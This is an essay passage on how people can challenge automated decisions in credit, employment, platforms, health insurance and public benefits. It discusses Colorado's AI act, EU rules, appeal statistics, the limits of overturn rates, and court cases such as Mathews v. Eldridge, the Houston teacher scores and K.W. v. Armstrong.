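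This distinction is sensible, though it relies on the reviewer to diagnose the problem correctly. A model can also work as designed and still be unreliable for one person, as with the equally accurate models that disagreed about Nowak. The draft nearly covered such cases when it mentioned atypical circumstances and relevant information that the software lacked.

The draft was less convincing in treating a full reversal as an indication that the review had been meaningful. That test would favour a reviewer who reversed every tenth refusal without reading any of them over one who carefully read a sound refusal and upheld it. Thornhill's proposal to record, at the time, what the human decision-maker considered would provide better evidence.

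Staney reports that the adopted rules ban software from assisting in the review at all. This makes reviews more expensive and presumably rules out even a program that would help a reviewer search a long file. But a second model trained on similar data could easily repeat the first one's mistake, and an applicant who had asked for a person would get another score instead.

### When a business can refuse a review

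The right to human review in Colorado applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed factors for judging this, including the size of the harm, whether it was reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the business. If the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that a review was reasonable. The deployer could rebut this by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. In all cases, the deployer had to prove its claim with specific evidence.

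That last rule matters because the applicant does not know what a review would cost. But the deployer is also the first to judge whether the review is reasonable, and an applicant it turns down cannot take that question to court under the act.

Technology companies object that too many reviews would harm the people who need them most. CCIA (2026), a trade association, argued in July that treating routine decisions the same way as dismissals would spread staff thinly across "a high volume of low stakes notifications". This concern is reasonable if every notice leads to a request for review. Existing appeal systems usually receive too few requests, as the health insurance figures later in this section show.

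The act excludes content moderation, so someone who loses a social media account has no right to a review under it. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A bank that closed an account after a fraud alert could probably rely on this exclusion, although the customer may urgently need to know what triggered the alert. Most health-care providers and health insurers are exempt from the review rules, except as employers, and insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law count as complying with the act.

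People also have no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". In Ruiz's case this might not matter, since correcting the false judgment should lead the bank to recalculate her score. But if the bank had never held the judgment and had simply bought a score from a credit agency, it would have no false fact to correct and would not have to change the score. Ruiz would have to find the agency and start again there. According to Crenshaw, the October draft required deployers to tell people within 15 days which other companies held the relevant data. The Chamber wanted deployers to have 45 days and to name only the company that had supplied them directly.

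Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue, though they keep their existing rights under discrimination and consumer law. Until 2030, a business that breaks the rules generally gets 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can act, unless it broke them knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature allocated $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around.

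Staney reports that a court order has put all enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### Whether a person made the original decision

Laws on automated decisions also need a way to determine whether a person was meaningfully involved. The burden of proof matters if a deployer can avoid the rules by claiming that someone was.

Colorado's adopted rules place the burden of proof on the deployer. If software gives an applicant a score or rank and a recruiter sees it before or while deciding, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter independently examined substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer has departed from the software's output also helps. Staney describes an example from the rules in which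 a hiring manager looks at every candidate's score but also interviews them all and reads their work samples. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it, whereas a manager who simply hires the first name on a ranked list cannot.

Crenshaw objected to the October draft, which tied the presumption partly to whether the software's output matched the final decision. Crenshaw argued that this would penalise accuracy, because the rules would cover a careful recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as accurate software. This criticism is fair, since agreement is weak evidence of influence. But the employer knows what the recruiter read and how long it took, and a rejected candidate can hardly find out. The burden on a careful employer is mostly keeping notes.

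California's privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but their scope is narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if, for each decision, someone at the business knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exclude smaller businesses, insurance and public benefits.

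Within that scope, California has a rule that Colorado does not: a business must let people opt out of the automated decision in advance or else let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. One of the exceptions covers software that only assesses whether someone can do a job or a course, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An opt-out would have spared Ruiz the scoring model, but a loan officer reading the same file could still have counted the false judgment against her.

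California's legislature has also considered special rules for workers. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2026, Senate Bill 947 barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers and required a person to check the output independently. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Requiring a check before a dismissal has an advantage over an appeal, because the worker keeps earning during the check and doesn't have to request one.

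Dutch courts have disagreed over whether humans were meaningfully involved when Uber dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted that argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. The dismissals therefore counted as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The same day, the appeal court also ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions about its drivers.

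The drivers mainly won information from Uber. That October, a court found that Uber had still not complied fully and owed €584,000 in penalties. But the rulings showed that a company cannot rely on merely having a review team. They came before the Dutch regulator's much larger fine for automated deactivations, and concerned individual drivers backed by a union and a campaign group.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than either American state. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account, even a provisional one. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. The people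 who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

The directive protects self-employed drivers and couriers, whom Colorado's employment rules leave out. But member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so there is no record yet of how well the reviews work. It also does not remove the problem the Amsterdam court dealt with, because a platform could give one employee 400 suspensions to approve each morning and claim that a human had made every decision.

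### Whether reviewers defer to the software

Some human reviewers do little more than approve what the software suggests. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a system at the US health insurer Cigna that flagged claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis. Company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to weigh the primary evidence. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up routine payments.

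Figures on how often reviewers disagree with software are harder to interpret. Poland used to sort unemployed people into three categories by computer, and job centre staff could change the result. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to government figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. This suggests that staff deferred to the software, probably in part because of heavy workloads, but perfect reviewers would have produced the same figure if the software had been wrong in only 0.58% of cases. To distinguish deference from accurate software, researchers need to know whether people override the software when it is wrong.

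*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score for each family and decided whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that staff had been less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the families, which evidently influenced their decisions.

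*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People did not follow advice from an algorithm more than advice from a human expert. In the second study, they were more inclined to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. The third study, of civil servants, did not find this pattern, but it took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the participants more careful.

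These experiments compare algorithms with experts, so they don't rule out that people defer too much to both. Ben Green is more pessimistic. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Green also warns that the policies can legitimise faulty software by letting agencies point to the human overseer, and argues that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

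The findings may conflict because the staff in Allegheny had information of their own and some time to use it, while Cigna's doctors had neither. This suggests that Colorado was right to require primary evidence. An appeal may also give a reviewer a better chance of catching a mistake than the first decision-maker had, because the applicant can point to it. An employee who approves a hundred refusals an hour is unlikely to notice one wrong court judgment, but would find it hard to miss after Ruiz had written to say that the date of birth wasn't hers.

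### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) probably sets up the largest system of appeals against automated decisions, for users of social media, online shops and other platforms. It covers the removals and account suspensions that Colorado's act leaves out. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons that identifies the rule the user supposedly broke, the facts behind the decision and any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by software alone. Small companies are mostly exempt.

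A user who loses an appeal can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. This costs the user little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to accept their decisions. Users can still go to court.

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems between 2024 and early 2026, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute-settlement bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

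People use the internal route so much because the notice arrives in the app, the complaint takes a few taps, and they usually know what the post said and whether it broke a rule. Ruiz had none of these advantages. A platform can also restore a post at almost no cost, whereas a bank that reverses a refusal has to lend money. Restoring a post does not necessarily repair the harm, though, since a shop that gets its account back in January has still lost its Christmas sales.

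The higher reversal rate at the outside bodies doesn't prove that they are better at finding mistakes. They see only cases that users cared enough to pursue after losing once. Platforms also sometimes fail to take part. Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on. Many of these reversals were default decisions, which it made in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the content, so they are weak evidence that the platform had been wrong.

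### How often people appeal and win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from health insurance in the United States, because the government requires many insurers to report them. The figures cover all refusals, including those made without software, so they cannot be used to measure how accurate the software is.

Patients who buy insurance through HealthCare.gov rarely appeal refused claims. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* that insurers refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks, or about 73 million claims. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these refusals. Insurers changed their decisions in 44% of the appeals, which amounts to fewer than one in 200 of all refusals.

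People in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance programme for older Americans, do much better. Their insurers often require approval before treatment. According to KFF's analysis of 2024 data, insurers refused 4.1 million such requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals at least in part.

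The difference may arise partly because a refusal before treatment gives the patient and the doctor a reason to act quickly, and the doctor knows how to describe a medical need. Many HealthCare.gov refusals concern bills for care the patient has already received, often for administrative reasons. Even in Medicare Advantage, more than 88% of refusals led to no appeal. Some of those refusals were surely correct, and in other cases the doctor may have sent a better request instead. But a reversal rate of 81% on appeal makes it hard to believe that everyone who gave up had a weak case.

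### Why most people never appeal

William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat's *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81) describes how an injury turns into a dispute. The injured person must first recognise the experience as harmful (naming), then hold someone else responsible (blaming), and then ask that person or organisation for a remedy (claiming). A dispute begins only if the request is refused. Most injuries never get that far, so disputes are a small and unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong.

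Ruiz could drop out at any stage. If the bank had lent her the money at a higher rate because of the false judgment, she might never have known she had lost anything. After a refusal, she knows about the loss but may blame her own finances. If she blames the bank, she may still decide that complaining is useless. Disclosing the software's role and the reasons for its result can help with naming and blaming. A simple form helps only with claiming, so it will do little for people who think they deserved the refusal.

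Research on administrative burden explains why people with a grievance may not pursue it. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with an organisation into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For Nowak, learning costs would include finding out that he can ask for a review and what evidence would help. Compliance costs would include getting old bank statements. The psychological costs might be the stress of waiting and the humiliation of having to prove that he pays his debts.

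People may not know about a right even when it has existed for years. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured Americans either did not know that they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, or thought they could not. Fear can also keep people from using a right. A job applicant may not want to challenge an employer she hopes to work for later, and a tenant may worry about annoying the landlord. Colorado's August draft prohibited retaliation against people who used their rights, but an applicant would struggle to prove that she was rejected for a job in October because of a complaint she made in March.

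Burdens discourage more than just people with weak cases. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied closures of US Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions and those with little education. The study concerns applications, but appeals usually require more paperwork, so there is no obvious reason why they would be easier for the same people.

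A deployer can change the number of appeals without changing anyone's legal rights. For example, it could put the appeal link in the refusal letter or behind three menus, ask for a one-sentence explanation or a notarised document, and restore or withhold access during the review.

### What an overturn rate leaves out

Organisations and their critics quote the overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions that a review changes, more often than any other figure. It is a poor measure of how many mistakes remain.

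A hypothetical lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the 1,000 wrongly refused, 2% (20 people) appeal, as do 0.2% (18 people) of the 9,000 rightly refused. A perfect reviewer reads all 38 appeals, overturns the 20 wrong decisions and upholds the rest. The process corrects only 2% of the errors and leaves 980 people wrongly refused, although its 53% overturn rate makes it look generous and effective.

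In general, let *w* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *u* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *v* the share of rightly refused people who appeal. With a perfect reviewer:

overturn rate = *wu* / (*wu* + (1 − *w*)*v*)

share of errors repaired = *u*

If *u* and *v* both become twenty times as large, the overturn rate stays the same, but the process repairs twenty times as many errors. Encouraging appeals can lower the overturn rate while repairing more errors, because it also brings in more people who were correctly refused.

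| Who appeals | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the wrongly refused, 0.2% of the rest | 38 | 20 | 53% | 2% |
| 40% of the wrongly refused, 4% of the rest | 760 | 400 | 53% | 40% |
| 60% of the wrongly refused, 30% of the rest | 3,300 | 600 | 18% | 60% |

A deployer judged by its overturn rate might be ashamed of the 18%, although that process corrects thirty times as many errors as the one in the first row. In the first row, 10% of the lender's refusals were wrong. The lender could mistakenly claim that more than 99.6% of the people it refused had accepted its decision, and its critics could mistakenly claim that over half of its refusals were wrong.

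The same problem affects a class action that began in November 2023 against UnitedHealth, a US insurer, over software that predicts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the software has an error rate of over 90%, because patients win more than nine in ten of their appeals. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes decisions about coverage. If patients do appeal and win at these rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals are strong evidence that those 18 patients should have received care, but almost no evidence about the 9,980 who didn't appeal, whose refusals might have been wrong much less often.

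Human reviewers also make mistakes, so a low overturn rate alone does not show whether refusals are mostly correct, reviewers defer to the software, or many people with weak cases appeal.

A better way to find the remaining errors is to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. The invented lender has 9,962 of these, and 980 are wrong. A careful reviewer who checked a sample of 500 should find about 49 mistakes. The lender could then estimate that nearly 1,000 people still had a wrong refusal. At €50 a review, this would cost €25,000. The lender could also look for a common cause among the mistakes, such as a faulty rule for matching names, and reopen every refusal which that cause had affected.

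Few of the laws in this section require anything like that. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on how many businesses received time to correct their violations. The report need not include how many people asked for a human review, how many decisions changed, or how many wrong refusals went unchallenged.

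## Challenging government decisions in administrative law

A benefits office must follow the legislation that created a benefit when deciding who receives it, whereas a bank can set its own criteria for a good borrower within the limits of discrimination and consumer law. Administrative law governs how public authorities use their powers, and it lets people challenge a benefits decision that doesn't follow the legislation.

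The rules differ between countries, but a public body generally needs legal authority for a decision. It usually has to notify the person affected, hear their side and give reasons, and a tribunal or court can review the decision. These duties mostly apply whether an official or software made the decision. A claimant can therefore rely on them without having to show that the decision was solely automated, which a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR would require.

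Suppose Carol Jensen receives $2,000 a month from her state for care at home. An assessor visits every year and fills in a form, which software uses to calculate her allowance. This year the assessor ticked "supervision" under eating, although Jensen needs someone to feed her, and the software cut her allowance to $1,200.

Jensen can dispute the false entry, as Tomasz Nowak could dispute the missed payment on his file. But unlike Nowak, whose lender could ignore his guarantor, she may also be able to dispute the software's rule. If state law grants whatever care is medically necessary, and the software counts only a fixed list of needs that leaves out her seizures, her allowance may be unlawful even if every entry is correct. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which sets out recommendations from a US workshop on automated government decisions, argues that software should never replace the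 legal criteria, and that claimants must be free to present facts it does not consider.

### Rules written by programmers

Much of this argument goes back to *Technological Due Process* (2008) by the law professor Danielle Citron. US agencies normally give a person notice and a chance to be heard when deciding that person's case, and give the public notice and a chance to comment when making a general rule. Citron argued that software can bypass both safeguards. A programmer who translates a benefits policy into code may misread or simplify it, and the code then applies the altered rule to everyone. The public never had a chance to comment on that rule, and a claimant at a hearing may not know it exists.

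One of Citron's examples was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to test their software, publish its code and keep an audit trail showing which rules produced each decision. Hearing officers would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. The audit trail would help Jensen most, because it would show that one tick under "eating" had cost her $800 a month.

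### Appeals on the merits and judicial review

In an appeal on the merits, a tribunal asks what the right decision would have been. Jensen could bring her carer to describe a typical meal, and the tribunal could restore the $2,000 itself.

In judicial review, a court decides only whether the authority acted lawfully. Even a judge who thought Jensen needed feeding would have to consider whether the state applied the right legal test, heard her and gave reasons. If it did not, the court would usually cancel the decision and send it back. The state could then lawfully cut her allowance again if it gave better reasons. But the court could also hold that the software's rule was unlawful, which would affect everyone whose allowance depended on it.

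| | Appeal on the merits | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What should the decision have been? | Did the authority act lawfully? |
| Evidence | The person can usually add new evidence | Mostly what the authority had in front of it |
| Usual result of winning | A new decision | The authority has to decide again |
| Effect on other people | Usually none | Can end an unlawful rule or practice |

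American disability benefits go through both kinds of review. Officials and then an administrative law judge look at the case afresh, but a federal court has to accept any finding of fact supported by "substantial evidence" (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1976). If a similar rule applied to Jensen, the assessor's form could count as substantial evidence despite the mistake. She would need to present her carer's account at the hearing, because it might be too late to do so in court.

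### How much process a benefit cut requires

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process of law, and benefits that a person already receives can count as property. *Mathews v. Eldridge* is the leading case on how much process the government must provide.

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for anxiety and back strain. In 1972 officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered, and stopped the payments. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but a decision took more than a year, and he wanted the hearing before the payments stopped. Welfare recipients had won that right in 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

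The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It told judges to weigh three things:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that existing procedures will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and work that the safeguards would involve

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court majority thought Eldridge had less to lose than a welfare recipient, since disability benefits did not depend on financial need. It trusted written reports from doctors who had examined the claimant, and noted that Eldridge could respond to the evidence before his payments stopped. It also expected hearings on demand to be expensive. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and that the family was sleeping in one bed.

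An automated cut like Jensen's differs from Eldridge's on at least the first two points. Jensen's care is based on need, and without it she might have to move into an institution. Her allowance depends on which boxes an assessor ticks and on a formula she may never have seen, so she has much less chance of catching a mistake than Eldridge did.

The test resembles a cost-benefit calculation. Let *p* be the chance of a wrong cut under existing procedures, *q* the chance with an extra safeguard, *V* the harm a wrong cut does and *C* the cost of the safeguard per person. The safeguard is worth having if:

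(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*

Suppose 12% of cuts are wrong, and each wrong cut does $6,000 of harm before an appeal succeeds, even if the state later repays the money. Sending people their completed forms and the calculation costs $20 per person and halves the error rate. That prevents $360 of expected harm per person, so the state should clearly do it. A hearing before every cut costs $500 and brings the error rate down to 2%. On its own, a hearing would prevent $600 of expected harm, so it would also be worth the cost. But once people have the calculation, a hearing prevents only another $240, so the state could reasonably refuse it.

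The Supreme Court said that financial cost alone does not settle the matter, and real harm to someone like Jensen is hard to value in money. The calculation also treats each case separately. Citron pointed out that having an expert examine the software may look too expensive for one claimant, but the findings can help everyone else the software has assessed. If an annual test cost $100,000 and covered 4,000 people, it would cost $25 per person.

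The judgment is less helpful to claimants where the majority wrote that due process rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Software that is right for 97% of people might meet that standard even if it is nearly always wrong for people with one uncommon condition.

### Houston teachers and their scores

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, software made by the private company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then adjusted for statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 was rated ineffective. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

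The teachers and their union sued in 2014, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas issued its decision in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* in 2017. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which never audited the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would.

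The district had told staff that it would not recalculate one teacher's score to correct a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, and that might change everyone else's score. Each score depended on all the others, so a teacher could verify hers only by checking everybody's data.

Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, and in 1982 an appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to retest the samples. By the same reasoning, a general account of EVAAS was not enough for the teachers. Smith did not think this entitled them to SAS's trade secrets. He wrote that if a public body bases dismissals on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy".

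Smith also quoted an earlier Supreme Court case on the purpose of due process, which is partly to prevent mistakes and partly to make people feel that the government has treated them fairly. These aims resemble two of the reasons remedies might matter to trust, which are that they limit losses and that a hearing is a sign of respect. A teacher who could speak at a hearing but not check her score would have little protection against mistakes and perhaps not much sense of being treated fairly.

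The ruling let the due process claim go to trial but did not decide it. The district had already stopped calculating the scores, and in October 2017 it settled. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed not to use the system and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees.

### Care budgets in Idaho

Jensen's case is loosely based on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in January 2012. Idaho's Medicaid programme, part of the US public health insurance system for people with low incomes, pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records their needs, and software turns the answers into an annual budget. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

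When Idaho cut people's budgets in 2011, its notices did not properly explain why. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the claimants, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its reasons "trade secrets". The federal court blocked the cuts. On appeal, the state argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property, but the appeals court disagreed and kept the block in place (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015).

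Once the claimants' lawyers could examine the software, they found serious problems. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state began with 3,512 records but used only 733. One of the discarded records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the software gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but they had never checked how many. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, 62% of reconsidered budgets had gone up, though an overturn rate is weak evidence about cases that were not reconsidered.

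The appeals process could not make up for this. Managers could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined that phrase, and managers gave no reasons when they refused. The person could then go to a hearing, but the hearing officer had no power to change a budget. The person also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Some 859 people had no legal guardian and no close relative living with them. A manager replied "I'm not aware that we do anything" when asked how the state made sure that people without help could appeal.

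Applying *Mathews*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill found that the claimants had a lot to lose and a high risk of losing it by mistake, and that written standards would cost little because they would make hearings quicker. The state could show people only the booklet's scoring pages and forbid them to share those pages. Winmill held that the unreliable software and the weak appeals process both violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving and testing the software, defining "health and safety", giving people the scoring pages and finding each of them a suitable representative.

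Idaho agreed in a 2016 settlement to replace the software, aiming to do so within two years. It missed that goal and a court deadline of June 2022. The publisher of the assessment it had chosen as a replacement would not let participants see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge found that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, and the state had to look for another assessment.

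In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Judge Winmill held the state in contempt for the delay. Winmill, who had been on the case for more than 13 years, also admitted that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising agreements to reform whole departments. According to the ACLU's page as of November 2025, Idaho still had no fair new system.

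The claimants have had protection in the meantime. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that their budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since July 2011 until the new system is ready, and that the state will pay trained representatives to help them appeal. For someone who depends on this care, keeping the old budget probably matters more than how soon the state finds better software.

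### The Netherlands, Italy and Spain

Some European courts have gone further than the Houston ruling and made authorities disclose how their software works. A Dutch case concerned nitrogen pollution from livestock farms near protected nature reserves. When granting permits, authorities relied on a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would add. Environmental groups that challenged some of these permits had trouble checking the calculations.

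In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, warned that a program such as AERIUS could put people at an unfair disadvantage if they could not see how it reached its results. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS fully, in good time and without being asked, so that people could contest them and judges could review them. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated home valuations for tax.

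The Italian cases arose after the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools across the country. Some teachers complained that it had ignored their preferences and sent them far from home. In April 2019, the Council of State ruled that the algorithm was itself a kind of administrative act, so the ordinary requirements of transparency and judicial review applied to it. People had to be able to find out who wrote it, how it reached decisions and what data it used, in terms they could understand. In December 2019, the court added that the software's supplier could not rely on confidentiality to withhold this information. It also said that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate.

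The Spanish Supreme Court has ordered the release of the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity suppliers use to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio (2025), a Spanish transparency group, explains that BOSCO gives no reasons for its answers. Civio asked for the code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision before the Supreme Court ruled.

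The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) quotes the second court's reasons. That court accepted an official's evidence that attackers could use the code to find weaknesses in BOSCO, reach tax or social security records, or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. It also said that the program was merely a tool in an administrative procedure and that people could still challenge the final decision. This argument was weak because a customer who gets a refusal without reasons has little idea what to challenge.

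The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. According to Civio, the judges found that the lower courts had taken the security claims at face value without weighing them against the public interest. They said copyright deserved less protection because the state owned the program and did not sell it. They also said an error in the code could have a "multiplier effect" and deny the discount to thousands of people. The judges thought outside scrutiny might make the program more secure.

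Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, stresses that the court decided only whether the government had to provide the code. No customer got a discount as a result. Civio later reported that it still had not received the code by the end of 2025, more than seven years after asking for it.

Source code would be of little use to Jensen, who would learn more from a page showing how each answer changed her allowance. It is more useful to an organisation with its own programmers. At the hearing in July 2025, Civio said it wanted at least the lines of code that made the decision, so that it could compare them with the criteria in the law. That comparison would detect the kind of error Citron described in Colorado.

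### Judicial review in the UK

People in the UK can usually appeal a benefit decision to an independent tribunal, which looks at the merits. Judicial review is normally a last resort. The claimant needs the court's permission and generally has to apply promptly, within three months at most. She must then show that the authority broke the law, followed an unfair procedure or acted irrationally.

Challenges to automated systems have succeeded on these ordinary grounds. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty in using facial recognition, partly because it had never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer's refusal to reveal details of its training data did not excuse the police.

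But such cases depend on the claimant finding out about the software. *AI and automation* (Leslie, 2024) describes research and a roundtable by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Lawyers and campaigners at the roundtable said that clients struggled to learn what part automation had played in decisions about them. Authorities often refused freedom of information requests by claiming that disclosure would harm law enforcement, with little thought about whether it would. A person has at most three months to bring a claim, and correspondence about how the system works could take up all of that time.

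This evidence comes from people who bring or support such challenges, so it cannot show how often secrecy prevents a challenge. But it explains why court rulings are a poor guide to how many systems are unlawful. Leslie adds that many clients depend on the authority they would be suing, and that authorities often resolve a client's problem before the case reaches court but keep using the system.

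### One error in thousands of cases

A serious objection to relying on appeals and judicial review is that they mostly deal with one person at a time. If a mistake in one line of code wrongly cuts thousands of allowances and few people appeal, most of the cuts will stand. The authority might find it cheaper to keep paying the few who appeal than to correct the code. Robodebt continued for years in much this way.

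A challenge to the rule itself can protect everyone the rule affects. In an Idaho class action, 16 people represented about 3,600, and the order blocking the cuts covered the whole class, including people who could not have read their own notices, let alone appealed.

An organisation's challenge can also be harder for the government to settle than an individual's. In 2020 a British migrants' rights charity challenged a Home Office tool that sorted visa applicants into risk categories, partly by nationality. The charity had no visa application of its own that the Home Office could grant to end the case. The challenge led the Home Office to stop using the tool before a hearing, so no court ruled on it.

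These challenges need money, expertise and a claimant the court will accept. Perry Keller and Archie Drake, in Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022), doubt that many groups outside professional campaigning organisations can bring them. They also note that courts generally look for harm to specific individuals, so a system that does a little harm to many people is difficult to challenge. In the Idaho case, the claimants' legal fees had reached $400,234 by 2016. The state was ordered to pay them under a civil rights law, but only after the lawyers had worked for four years.

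Keller and Drake acknowledge another criticism, that campaigning groups appoint themselves to represent the public. A group might care more about setting a precedent than getting a quick settlement for the people affected. The objection is weaker where a court must approve the group's role and the terms of any settlement, as in a US class action.

### Whether judges defer to software

Judges may also be reluctant to question a technical system they do not fully understand. In the Houston case, the teachers argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, but they lost on that point. Their own expert had agreed that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant raising test results. Smith wrote that the constitutional standard is loose enough to let governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results".

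Courts can also avoid the question by attributing the decision to a person. In a 2023 immigration case, a Canadian federal judge dismissed an applicant's complaint about software used to process the file, because a visa officer had made the decision. The judge did not ask how far the software had shaped what the officer saw.

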